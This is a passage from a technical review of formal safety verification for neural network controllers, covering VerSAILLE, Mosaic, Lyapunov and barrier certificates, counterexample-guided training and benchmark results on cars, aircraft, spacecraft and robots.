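Control engineers have already proved many control strategies safe by hand or with proof software. Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, transfers such a proof to a neural network. It starts with a control envelope, a rule defining which actions are permitted in each state, and a proof that the robot stays safe whichever permitted action it takes. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems in which a computer makes decisions and physical quantities follow differential equations.

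Their main example is a car that follows another. Let p be the gap between them, v the speed at which the gap is closing, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between control decisions. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that remains true once it is true:

p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B).

The car can still avoid a crash by braking fully if its gap p exceeds v²/(2B), where v is the closing speed and B is the deceleration under full braking. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits the car to hold its speed only if p − T·v, the gap at the next decision a time T later, will also exceed v²/(2B). Teuber and colleagues set B = 100 and T = 0.1. At a closing speed of 50, the car needs a gap of more than 12.5 to brake safely. A gap of 15 is enough, but the envelope forbids holding speed because that would reduce the gap to 10.

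VerSAILLE then produces a query about whether any state inside the invariant leads the network to choose an action outside the envelope. If a sound verifier proves that no such state exists, the original proof covers every action the network takes from inside the invariant. The next state then also satisfies the invariant, and the induction proceeds as it does for certificates. The query does not need to simulate the equations of motion because the original proof already accounts for them. Engineers do that proof once and reuse the same formulas after each retraining.

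For the cart, the envelope is the rule from the start of this section, u ≤ d − 0.5, and the invariant is d ≥ 0.5. The original controller violates the envelope at d = 2, where it moves the cart 2 metres and the limit is 1.5 metres.

A counterexample on this route is a state in which the network takes an action that the envelope does not permit, so the old proof of safety no longer applies to the robot. The robot may still not crash, because the envelope can be stricter than necessary or the robot may never reach that state. Teuber and colleagues therefore simulated the car from states that their tool had flagged, and found one trajectory that ended in a crash after a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25.

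### How Mosaic turns one counterexample into a region

VerSAILLE's queries contain nonlinear terms such as v² and combine many conditions with "and" and "or". The verifiers that Teuber and colleagues build on accept only linear conditions in a fixed arrangement. Their algorithm Mosaic lets those verifiers handle VerSAILLE's queries.

The method begins by adding linear approximations of each curved condition to the query. The differences between the approximations and the true conditions create spurious counterexamples. In one deliberately crude illustration, the approximation sets the required gap at 50²/(2B) = 12.5 for every speed up to 50, although the true requirement at a speed of 20 is only 2.

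Mosaic then divides the input space into non-overlapping tiles and gives each tile one linear query that lists all the forbidden outputs for that tile. Without this grouping, a verifier would analyse the same inputs once for every combination of conditions. For one collision-avoidance network, direct expansion could produce up to 39 trillion combinations, while Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

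When the verifier finds a counterexample in a tile, Mosaic records the phase of every ReLU at that point. All inputs with the same phases form a region in which the network computes a single linear formula. If the verifier returns d = 1.4 for the original cart, the region runs from 2/3 to 2 metres, and this one counterexample is enough to show that every distance in it above 1 metre is unsafe. The rest of the unsafe range, up to 3 metres, lies in the neighbouring region.

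Mosaic uses the same linear formula to filter out false alarms. It gives an SMT solver the region, the formula and the original curved conditions, and the solver checks whether any point in the region violates those conditions. If none does, Mosaic discards the region. The solver reasons only about the network's few inputs, so the number of neurons no longer matters. By contrast, when Teuber and colleagues gave six general-purpose solvers the entire cruise-control problem, none solved it for either of two networks, and three ran for 12 hours without an answer.

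The search continues until it has covered every region that contains a candidate counterexample. For ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, Mosaic is sound and complete. The number of regions can in principle double with each neuron, though Teuber and colleagues report far fewer in practice.

### Results for cars and aircraft

For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues analysed a network with two layers of 64 neurons, one with four such layers, and a retrained version of the four-layer network. The runs took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. The four-layer network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. Its analysis took 87 seconds with the coarsest approximation, and the filter removed 1,889 spurious regions. Finer approximations did not reliably help. The next setting took 300 seconds on the same network and left 5,604 spurious regions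 to filter. After retraining on the counterexamples, the network was safe except at gaps below 0.08 and low relative speeds, where an emergency brake can take over. It took 124 seconds to prove the network safe in all other cases, for a trip of any length.

Teuber and colleagues also tried four reachability tools on 0.009% of the same state space. One took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and the others reached no verdict. VerSAILLE has an advantage in this comparison because it starts with a proof of the invariant, which the reachability tools lack. But when the team tried to give one of the tools that invariant, the tool could represent the curved boundary only approximately, and with one choice of settings it "verified" the network that has known counterexamples.

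The aircraft study concerns networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. (They are separate from the ACAS Xu networks, which advise on turns.) Each has six layers of 45 neurons, and the system uses a different network depending on the previous advice. Teuber and colleagues checked every input in the operating range for an intruder in level flight:

| Previous advice | Result | Time for full analysis | Counterexample regions | Time to first |
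|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | None | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | None | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
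| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

In one counterexample, the network tells the pilot to climb and then reverses its advice, leading to a near collision six seconds later. The number of regions does not indicate how common such failures are, because regions differ in size.

The two "safe" results are narrow. They leave out the advice "clear of conflict", and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for both networks. The result for "do not climb" also depended on the filter, because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms that would have blocked the proof.

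In a third study, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The network completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, but their tool then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Testing missed the failures because they required particular sequences of gusts that random wind almost never produces.

### When the model differs from the robot

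All of these proofs assume that the model covers everything the robot can do and that the controller acts on schedule. They also assume that the controller receives the true state, unless the analysis includes sensing errors, as Lin and colleagues' does. In the cruise-control model, the car in front drives at constant speed. If it brakes sharply, the proof is still mathematically correct but doesn't rule out a collision.

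Small errors in movement can make a robot unsafe, just as large ones can. The gentler cart stays safe if its wheels carry it 10% further than the controller commands, because it still stops short of the limit. But suppose the floor slopes and the cart rolls an extra 5 centimetres at each step. From d = 0.5, where the controller commands no movement, it rolls to 0.45 and breaks the rule.

Engineers can allow for such errors by including a bounded disturbance in the model. Reachability analysis then computes larger sets. For certificates, Li and colleagues weaken the decrease condition so that a disturbance may add up to some amount ν to V at each step:

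V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ν.

The robot stays in the region where V is at most ρ, provided that ν/κ ≤ ρ and the next state always stays in the box. For example, if κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 is enough, because 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1. The guarantee covers all disturbances up to the stated size but no larger ones. For envelopes, the logical model can also include uncertainty, and software can generate a monitor that checks during operation whether the robot still behaves as the model predicts. The monitor can detect that the proof no longer applies, though perhaps too late to prevent an accident.

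Many robots have no reliable equations of motion, so engineers train a second network to predict how the robot will move. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees then hold for the learned dynamics. An error in the learned model can hide a real violation or produce a counterexample that the physical robot would never exhibit. The checks described so far cannot detect such a false counterexample, because simulating the trajectory in the same model reproduces it. Only a better model or a trial on the robot can expose it.

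Shen and Chou suggest measuring the model's errors and enlarging the reachable sets to account for them, for example with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error margins from past data. The safety guarantee then becomes probabilistic. Nath and colleagues point out that conformal prediction also assumes future data resemble past data in a specific statistical sense, and data from a robot under feedback control often do not.

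There is still little evidence from physical robots. Nath and colleagues drove a wheeled robot along paths in two demonstration tasks, and it stayed inside the computed sets. Shen and Chou ran their planner on a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block, but they describe that test as qualitative.

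## How do counterexamples guide the training of a controller and its safety proof?

A one-step safety proof requires a controller that satisfies the condition, and often a certificate. Engineers rarely have either at the start, so counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) searches for both by repeatedly training a candidate and verifying it.

### The loop and its loss function

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the two parts of the loop as a learner and a verifier. The learner makes a guess that only has to work on a finite set of points, and the verifier tries to extend it to the whole domain. The loop has four steps:

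1. Choose a set S of sample states, usually at random.
2. Train a candidate until it satisfies the condition at every state in S.
3. Ask the verifier whether any state in X violates the condition.
4. If the verifier proves that none does, stop. If it returns a counterexample, add that state to S and go back to step 2.

In step 2, the learner reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the candidate violates the condition on S. The cart must satisfy d' ≥ 0.5, so a suitable loss is

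L = Σ ReLU(0.5 − d'), summed over every distance d in S.

Each unsafe distance adds the size of its violation to the sum, and safe distances add nothing. The loss is therefore zero exactly when the candidate is safe at every stored distance. The loss does not cover the distances in between, so the loop needs a verifier to check them.

### Three candidates for the cart

Suppose S starts with d = 0.6 and d = 4. The original controller is safe at both, so its loss is zero. The verifier then returns d = 2, from which the cart reaches the wall. Adding this distance to S raises the loss to 0.5, and the learner has to make the cart move less from d = 2.

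One controller that does so is u = ReLU(1.5d − 1) − 2 ReLU(d − 1.5), though a real learner would produce less round weights. From d = 2 the cart now moves 1 metre and stops 1 metre from the wall. But the second neuron slows the cart only when d is greater than 1.5, so the controller is otherwise unchanged. The verifier returns d = 1.5, where the cart moves 1.25 metres and ends up too close to the wall.

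The third candidate, u = ReLU(0.75d − 0.5), halves the output of the first neuron and drops the second.

| Candidate | d' from d = 2 | d' from d = 1.5 | Unsafe distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.25 | between 1 and 3 |
| Second | 1 | 0.25 | between 1 and 5/3 |
| Third | 1 | 0.875 | none |

The verifier can prove the third candidate safe without splitting. The neuron's input ranges from −0.125 to 2.5, and replacing the ReLU with its upper line gives

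d' ≥ (2d + 2.5)/7.

The right side is lowest at d = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, which the rule allows. The cart also never moves backwards, so its next distance is again between 0.5 and 4 metres. The same one-step result then applies at every later step, so the cart is safe for as long as it runs.

The first candidate was already unsafe at d = 1.5. If the verifier had returned that distance first, the second candidate would have failed on the stored data, so the choice of counterexample affects the number of rounds.

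A cart that never moves also has zero loss, but a useful controller has to move the cart as well as keep it safe.

### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, used the loop to prove both properties for a simulated spacecraft that docks with another. The craft weighs 12 kilograms and moves in a plane, with up to 1 newton of thrust along each axis. Its state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities. It has to reach a square 0.7 metres wide around the other craft without ever exceeding a speed limit, in metres per second, of

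0.2 + 0.002054 × distance in metres.

The verifier was Marabou, which needs piecewise-linear conditions, so the team replaced the curved speed limit with a stricter approximation.

Reinforcement learning alone gave erratic results. The team trained networks of seven sizes and simulated each on 4,000 trajectories. Most of the networks docked every time, but larger ones were not reliably safer. The network with two layers of 32 neurons kept to the speed limit in only 5% of runs, compared with 100% for two layers of 64 and 92% for two layers of 200. Docking also took about 50 steps or more on average, too many to verify by chaining together one copy of the network per step.

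The team instead trained a second network, V, as a reach-while-avoid certificate. It combines the roles of a Lyapunov function and a barrier function in three conditions, with α greater than β and ε greater than zero:

- V is at most β at every starting state.
- Wherever V is at most β and the craft has not yet docked, V falls by at least ε in the next step.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state.

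A craft that starts with V at or below β can only move to lower values until it docks, so it cannot enter an unsafe state, where V is higher. Because V falls by at least ε at each step and has a lowest value, the craft must dock within (β − lowest V)/ε steps. With the study's settings (β = 1, ε = 10⁻⁷ and V = −10 in the docking square), that limit is at least 110 million steps. The certificate therefore proves that the craft will dock but gives almost no useful information about when.

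Mandal and colleagues simplified the training with a technique they call filtering. They fixed V at −10 in the docking square and at 1.2 in the unsafe region, so that the third condition holds automatically. The loss then covers only the first two conditions:

O = 1 × average of ReLU(δ₁ + V(x) − β) over starting states
 + 10 × average of ReLU(δ₂ + ε + V(x') − V(x)) over states where V must fall.

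Here x' is the state that follows x, and δ₁ and δ₂ are small safety margins. The second term has the larger weight because its condition is harder to satisfy.

The team first trained the controller, which had two layers of 20 neurons, to dock using ordinary reinforcement learning. In each round of the loop that followed, they trained the controller and the certificate together until the loss reached zero, then ran Marabou. If Marabou found a counterexample, they sampled points around it, added them to the data and retrained. The loop stopped when Marabou proved that no counterexample remained, or after 12 hours.

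They ran five trials for each of five starting areas, all squares centred on the docking point. The last two columns cover only the successful runs with filtering:

| Starting square extends to | Successes without filtering | Successes with filtering | Mean rounds | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.6 | 1.4 h |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4.8 | 1.9 h |
| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 h |
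| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | – |

At 3 metres, three of the five runs hit the time limit and are left out of the average, so the falling number of rounds does not mean that larger areas are easier.

To extend the proof to greater distances, the team trained a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate. The first takes the craft from nearby to the docking square. The second starts further out and only has to bring the craft to a state where the first certificate's V is at most β, which is a much larger target than the docking square. The first controller then takes over. With two stages, all five trials succeeded at 4 metres, where a single certificate had always failed. With five stages, the proof reached 11 metres, and the final stage needed between one and five rounds.

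The fastest five-stage run took 5.7 hours in total and the slowest took 9.1. Both totals include only the fastest run of each earlier stage, and the first stage failed in three of its five trials. Running time also depends heavily on chance. Two second-stage runs starting from the same first-stage certificate took 1.6 hours with three rounds and 5.8 hours with eight.

The team also made the task easier to verify. In the companion paper *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues explain that they cut the original benchmark's starting distance from 150 metres to 5 and the width of each hidden layer from 256 neurons to 20. Even the 11-metre proof is therefore far from covering the original problem.

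### Stored counterexamples as training data

A network trained on a single counterexample can correct its output at that point and remain wrong right beside it. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) found that this often produces a long series of counterexamples close to one another. They therefore add 20 random points from the neighbourhood of each counterexample to the training data. Including points that don't violate the condition is harmless, because a valid certificate has to satisfy it there too. In one of their examples, a network with two hidden neurons became a valid Lyapunov function on its third version, after two counterexamples, as the cart did. Mandal and colleagues address the same problem by sampling nearby points and retraining at a fiftieth of the original learning rate.

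The training set must also keep its older data. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, warn that a network trained only on the newest failures would probably overfit to them and lose behaviour that was already correct. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car and a quadrotor along set paths. Each counterexample is a whole trajectory that identifies where the network needs more examples, and a slower controller that plans several steps ahead supplies the correct action for states along it. The method succeeded on 44 of 50 tasks, and 40 of those took no more than five rounds.

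That success is weaker than a proof, because the loop stopped when its falsifier found no violation. For one of the car networks, 250 rounds of the gradient-based search found no violation, but 250 random simulations found two. A loop that relied on the gradient search would have accepted that network. In contrast, on all ten quadrotor networks in the comparison, only the gradient search found violations.

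When the loop trains a certificate, the learner can also remove a counterexample without correcting the fault. A barrier condition applies only where the barrier function h is zero or more. If the learner makes h negative at the counterexample, the condition no longer applies there and the loss falls, but the proof covers a smaller region. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) counters this with a loss term that penalises a safe region below a chosen size. In the docking study, the condition on starting states has a similar effect. *LLM2Cert* (2026), in which a language model proposes the certificates, instructs the model to respond to a counterexample in a stability proof by changing the certificate or the controller, not by simply restricting the region. A new proposal also requires a counterexample that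 the system has confirmed and independently replayed, so a solver timeout is not enough to prompt one.

The kind of counterexample the loop stores depends on the problem. For systems whose next movement depends on both past and present states, *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) adds whole violating histories to the training set.

### Stored counterexamples as a first test

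Testing a candidate on the stored states can also rule it out before the verifier starts. Running a small network on a few hundred states takes a fraction of a second, while one verifier call can take minutes or hours. A candidate that fails at any stored state is wrong, but the verifier still has to check one that passes, because it may fail elsewhere, as the cart's second controller did.

Shakhesi and colleagues build this test into training by sending a candidate to the verifier only when its loss is exactly zero on all stored states, including every earlier counterexample. If the loss doesn't reach zero within a set number of passes through the data, training restarts from new weights. Mandal and colleagues also wait for zero loss before they call Marabou.

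Neither study measures how much time the test saves, and a search of the literature found no other study that does. The potential saving must vary widely, because verification takes up very different shares of the total time. In Abate and colleagues' experiments, verification took 1.28 of 12.01 seconds on one system and 33.11 of 33.27 seconds on another. The test probably helps most when the learner does not train directly on the stored states, as when a language model writes the candidates, because a new candidate may then repeat an old mistake.

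### Why the loop may never end

The loop always ends for a finite program, but it may never end for a robot, which has infinitely many states. Suppose a cart controller is u = kd, where the single weight k lies between −1 and 1 and a negative k makes the cart reverse. Any k of zero or less is safe. Suppose also that the learner always chooses the largest k that is safe at the stored distances, and the verifier always returns the midpoint of the unsafe range. With only d = 4 stored, the learner chooses k = 0.875, which is unsafe at every distance below 4. The verifier returns 2.25, and k drops to 0.78. The next two counterexamples, 1.375 and 0.9375, lower k to 0.64 and then 0.47. Each counterexample lies halfway between the previous one and 0.5, so k approaches zero but never reaches it. The loop therefore never ends, even though half of the allowed weights are safe.

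A safety margin stops this. If the learner has to achieve d' ≥ 0.6 at the stored distances, while the verifier still checks for 0.5, the fifth candidate has k = −0.12 and is safe. d' changes by at most 2 metres for each metre of d, so a new counterexample, where d' is below 0.5, must be more than 5 centimetres from every stored distance, where d' is at least 0.6. At most 70 points can be that far apart in a range of 3.5 metres, so the loop has to stop.

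*Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems* (Masti, Fabiani and colleagues, 2023) uses a margin of this kind to prove that its loop ends. The method designs controllers for linear systems whose parameters are unknown but lie in a bounded set. A counterexample is a choice of parameters from that set for which the current controller fails. The proof covers linear controllers with quadratic Lyapunov functions. For these, the learner solves a convex problem, so it either finds a solution for all the stored systems or establishes that none exists with the chosen settings.

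Shrinking the set of possible parameters gives another guarantee. In the one-weight example, the stored distance d = 4 rules out every k above 0.875. If the learner picks the middle of the remaining range, −0.0625, instead of its upper end, it finds a safe weight immediately. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) applies this idea to Lyapunov functions with several parameters. Each counterexample cuts away part of the parameter space along a flat boundary, and the learner chooses a central point of what remains. After a limited number of cuts, the learner has either found a solution or shown that the set of solutions contains no ball of a chosen small radius.

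This works if the conditions are linear in the parameters, such as when V is a weighted sum of fixed functions. They are not linear in the weights of a multilayer network, because each layer's weights multiply the outputs of the previous layer. Hsieh and colleagues only certify an existing closed loop and do not train a controller. They suspect that training controllers with this method would produce ones that barely satisfy the stability condition, since it stops at the first candidate that passes.

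Hsieh and colleagues' algorithm is guaranteed to terminate, but it can stop without a verdict, as it did for a pendulum under neural control. The controller reacted so sharply that the verifier would have needed impractically dense samples. A separate check, which used equations that the first verifier lacked, showed that the candidate was valid.

For neural networks, a margin could still limit the number of counterexamples if the weights were bounded and training always reached zero loss, but gradient descent does not guarantee zero loss. Abate and colleagues say they cannot guarantee termination, and they stop after 100 rounds. Their results also show that a more flexible network can perform worse. For one system, a single layer of 50 neurons yielded a proof for a circle of radius 500 in 12 seconds, while all five of the two-layer networks they tried ran out of time at a radius of 200.

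More recent results are similarly uneven. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) studies certificates that show neighbouring trajectories converge. On a three-dimensional problem, its method produced a proof in 11 of 20 runs, with a median of two retraining rounds, and the other nine runs were inconclusive. In a separate comparison, a CEGIS learner succeeded in all 20 runs at one setting and in none of 40 runs at two others. Giving the verifier more time, without retraining, produced proofs in two of those 40 runs, so it had stopped too early on two valid candidates.

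Li and colleagues add that CEGIS typically needs specially designed starting weights and may produce a network that is hard to verify. The counterexamples steer training towards a correct candidate, but the loss does not favour one that is easy to verify. Certified training addresses this by including the verifier's bounds in the loss.

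## Which counterexamples help most?

In the cart example, the worst violation, d = 2, led to a second controller that was still unsafe between 1 and 5/3 metres. The milder violation d = 1.5 would have ruled that controller out, and a handful of random violations probably would have too. A third of the original unsafe interval, from 1 to 3 metres, lies below 5/3, so ten random distances from that interval would rule out the second controller about 98% of the time.

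A verifier can stop at the first violation it finds or continue until it has the worst one. Gradient attacks such as PGD produce large batches of violations without a verifier. Some recent methods estimate which regions contain violations and sample states from them. A more informative counterexample can reduce the number of training rounds, but finding it usually takes longer.

### The first violation or the worst

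Boetius and colleagues compared early-exit and optimal modes of the same verifier, ERAN, in counterexample-guided repair. Each mode returned one counterexample per round, so the results reflect the quality of the counterexamples, not their number. The larger networks were 34 of the ACAS Xu networks and a classifier of handwritten digits. The ACAS Xu networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice even when the other aircraft was distant and slow. The digit classifier had to become robust to small changes in 25 images at a time, for 50 different groups.

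On these networks, the optimal mode usually needed fewer rounds. It was still slower in most cases, because searching for the worst violation took more time than the reduction in rounds saved. Within three hours, the early-exit mode repaired every ACAS Xu network and handled every group of digits. The optimal mode succeeded on about 82% of the networks and 96% of the groups, and ran out of time on the rest. On two smaller types of network, the running times seldom differed by more than 30 seconds. The repaired networks were about equally accurate in both modes.

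In theory, the worst violation has a clear advantage. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs θ − x for x between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative, and the learner picks the θ closest to zero that works for all stored inputs. The worst violation is at x = 1, so an optimal verifier leads the learner to the right answer, θ = 1, after one counterexample. An early-exit verifier could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. The learner would set θ to each value in turn and never get past 1/2. A real verifier is very unlikely to return such a sequence, and in the experiments no repair needed an exceptionally large number of rounds.

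In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) asked whether CEGIS can solve more problems if the verifier always returns the minimal counterexample, meaning the smallest in some fixed ordering. Boetius and colleagues point out that the minimal counterexample is the worst violation if the ordering ranks counterexamples by severity.

Jha and Seshia proved that minimal counterexamples give a learner no more power than arbitrary ones. In their setting, a program accepts some natural numbers and rejects the others, and a counterexample is a number that the candidate program wrongly accepts. Suppose the verifier returns 7. For each smaller number that its candidate accepts, the learner can submit a test program that accepts only that number. The smallest number that the verifier rejects is the minimal counterexample, and finding it takes at most seven extra queries.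 The learner needs to store only a few numbers during this search, so the result holds for both limited and unlimited memory.

This result is of limited use in robotics. The proof ignores the time that extra queries take, but one query about a robot can take hours, and Jha and Seshia leave the speed of the loop to future research. The proof also relies on the fact that only finitely many numbers lie below 7, whereas infinitely many distances lie below 1.4 metres. The result doesn't conflict with the θ − x example, because Jha and Seshia's learner can send its own test queries, while the learner in that example only reacts to the counterexamples it receives.

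Restricting the size of counterexamples changes which problems the loop can solve. If the verifier reports only counterexamples below a fixed size, the loop becomes strictly weaker. If the verifier instead reports only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example so far, a learner with limited memory can solve some problems that it otherwise couldn't, but can no longer solve some others. It gains problems because it can reconstruct correct examples that it had to forget by observing which test queries the verifier answers. A learner with unlimited memory doesn't need to reconstruct examples, so the restriction only reduces what it can solve.

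### Many cheap violations

If early-exit counterexamples are good enough, training may not need a verifier until the end. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, tried this for controllers trained together with a Lyapunov function. In each round, they ran PGD from many random states and added the resulting batch to the stored data. They began with a small box of states and gradually enlarged it. They also penalised large weights to make the eventual proof easier.

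Yang, Dai and colleagues ran alpha-beta-CROWN only after training. This final stage calls the verifier several times to search for the largest threshold ρ that it can prove, although the team describes it as running the verifier once. The final proofs took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 39 seconds for a path-following vehicle and 1.1 hours for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. A harder version of the quadrotor, which senses its surroundings with six lidar rays, took 8.9 hours. The team concludes that counterexamples that take little compute to find are enough to guide training.

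The condition they trained on mattered as much as the source of the counterexamples. They required V to decrease only in the region below the threshold, as in the "or else" condition described earlier. When they required V to decrease throughout the box, PGD kept finding violations on both quadrotor tasks, and no proof was possible.

Boetius and colleagues also tested a PGD-type falsifier, calling the verifier only when the falsifier found no more counterexamples. On the digit classifier, this was the fastest method in 70% of cases. The falsifier was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and could find larger violations, so it sometimes gave the benefit of the optimal mode in a fraction of the time. On the ACAS Xu networks, it generally found no counterexamples. Another falsifier, SpecAttack, did find them, again about ten times as fast as the verifier, but the overall gain was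 smaller. In some cases its counterexamples led to more rounds of repair or made the final proof slower.

Slow final proofs are also the main weakness that later work found in PGD training. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose team includes three members of the earlier one, argues that training on individual states does nothing to tighten the verifier's bounds. For example, the original cart is safe between 3 and 4 metres, so PGD finds no violation there and the loss is zero. But the crude bounds from the first section allow a next distance as low as −1, so a verifier that relied on them would have to split the range. A loss based on those bounds would be 1.5, which would push the learner towards a controller that is easier to verify.

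Their method, CT-BaB, trains on boxes as well as points. It divides the state space into tens of thousands of boxes and computes the verifier's bound on the violation in each. The loss penalises every box that the bound can't prove safe, and after each pass through the data the program halves those boxes. When training ends, the verifier starts from the boxes that training produced. In the table, region size is the volume of states with a proof of stability, and the times cover only the final proof:

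| System | Time after PGD training | Time after CT-BaB | Region after PGD training | Region after CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 33 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
| Path following, large torque | 39 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Quadrotor | 1.1 h | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor, partial sensing | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last region is 164 times as large as before, though it still fills only about a thousandth of the box under study. Without loading the boxes from training, the proof for this region had not finished after 12 hours. CT-BaB often takes longer to train, although its total time was lower on this largest system. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds, because Shi and colleagues also changed the part of the loss that encourages a large region.

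CT-BaB's loss still includes PGD, which removes most violations quickly and leaves the bounds less to correct. Counterexamples that take little compute to find are therefore still useful in this method, but the bounds now shape the network too.

### Samples from whole violating regions

Work on neural Hamilton-Jacobi certificates still trains on individual states but gets them from a different source. The certificate V is a network that estimates the worst constraint violation on the robot's future path under a fixed controller, so states with V ≤ 0 are predicted to be safe. (Lin and colleagues' value function has the opposite sign.) The verifier has to prove that every state with V ≤ 0 obeys the safety rule and that the next state also has V ≤ 0.

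In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) first train V approximately, then remove violations with gradient attacks, and finally call a mixed-integer solver. They run the attacks before the solver because a newly trained certificate usually has many counterexamples and each solver call returns only one. If the solver finds a counterexample that the attacks missed, the program returns to the attacks.

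They found that violations become extremely sparse as the number of state variables grows, and that ordinary gradient steps are inefficient along the edge of the region, so their search turns to follow the edge when it gets close. The certified region also shrank during training, sometimes until nothing was left. To counter this, they reward the network for including any state that obeys the safety rule and enters the region in one step.

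In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (October 2026), Clement, Pierro and colleagues identify another problem with the attacks. A gradient attack explores only the neighbourhood of its current point. If every attack misses a violation, the program wrongly treats the certificate as ready and starts the solver. The solver takes a long time to find the violation, training resumes with one more counterexample, and the same thing can happen again.

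Their alternative is to map the violating regions before sampling from them. The program draws states from the whole space and labels each one by whether it violates either condition. It then trains an ensemble of decision trees on random subsets of these states. Each tree divides the space into boxes using a series of tests such as "is the speed above 2?". The program keeps the boxes that the trees consistently label as violating. With a stated level of confidence, these cover at least a chosen share of the total violating volume. In practice the share has to be below 100%, because enumerating the regions exactly, as Mosaic does for networks with few inputs, is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

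The tree method builds on RF-ProVe, from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. RF-ProVe is meant to describe the inputs that produce a given output, so its developers have to limit how many inputs in its regions don't produce that output. Such wrong inputs do little harm in training, because Clement and colleagues' program samples states from the boxes, checks each one exactly against the two conditions and trains only on real violations. An oversized box therefore wastes some samples, but violations that no box covers go uncorrected.

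The program stores the sampled states in a buffer and uses them to update V. If the buffer contains too few states, the program searches near known violations. It recomputes the boxes at regular intervals because each update moves the violating regions. After a set number of rounds without a new counterexample, it calls the mixed-integer solver. The final guarantee comes only from the solver, which either proves both conditions or returns a counterexample for the buffer. If the solver reaches no verdict, training continues.

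Clement and colleagues compared this with PGD followed by the same solver, on four of Yang, Hu and colleagues' tasks and a new one for a small racing car, the RoboRacer. "Region" is the percentage of truly safe states, as estimated by simulation, that the certificate includes. All figures are averages over three runs:

| Task (state variables) | Region, PGD | Region, trees | Solver calls, PGD | Solver calls, trees | Total time, PGD | Total time, trees |
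|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 min | 1.8 min |
| Unicycle (3) | 94.3% | 94.6% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 97 min | 21 min |
| RoboRacer (4) | none | 61.6% | – | 6.3 | timeout | 29 min |
| Cart-pole (4) | 45.9% | 45.0% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 139 min | 33 min |
| Robot arm (6) | 49.0% | 69.9% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 133 min | 29 min |

The tree method was faster on every task, but how much faster is uncertain. For PGD on the unicycle and the robot arm, the standard deviation of the time is larger than the average, so one slow run out of the three probably accounts for much of the gap. Fewer solver calls don't explain all of the time saved. On the pendulum, each method called the solver once, for 4.2 and 2.6 seconds, so nearly all the time saved was in training.

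The certified region is slightly smaller on the cart-pole, a pole balancing on a moving cart, although the abstract reports larger regions on all benchmarks. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the cart-pole's curved violating regions, which boxes fit poorly. The gains on the pendulum and unicycle are below one percentage point. The region grew substantially only on the robot arm and the RoboRacer, and PGD produced no certificate for the RoboRacer. The final proof for the robot arm took 69.5 seconds, against 47 with PGD, perhaps because the region was larger.

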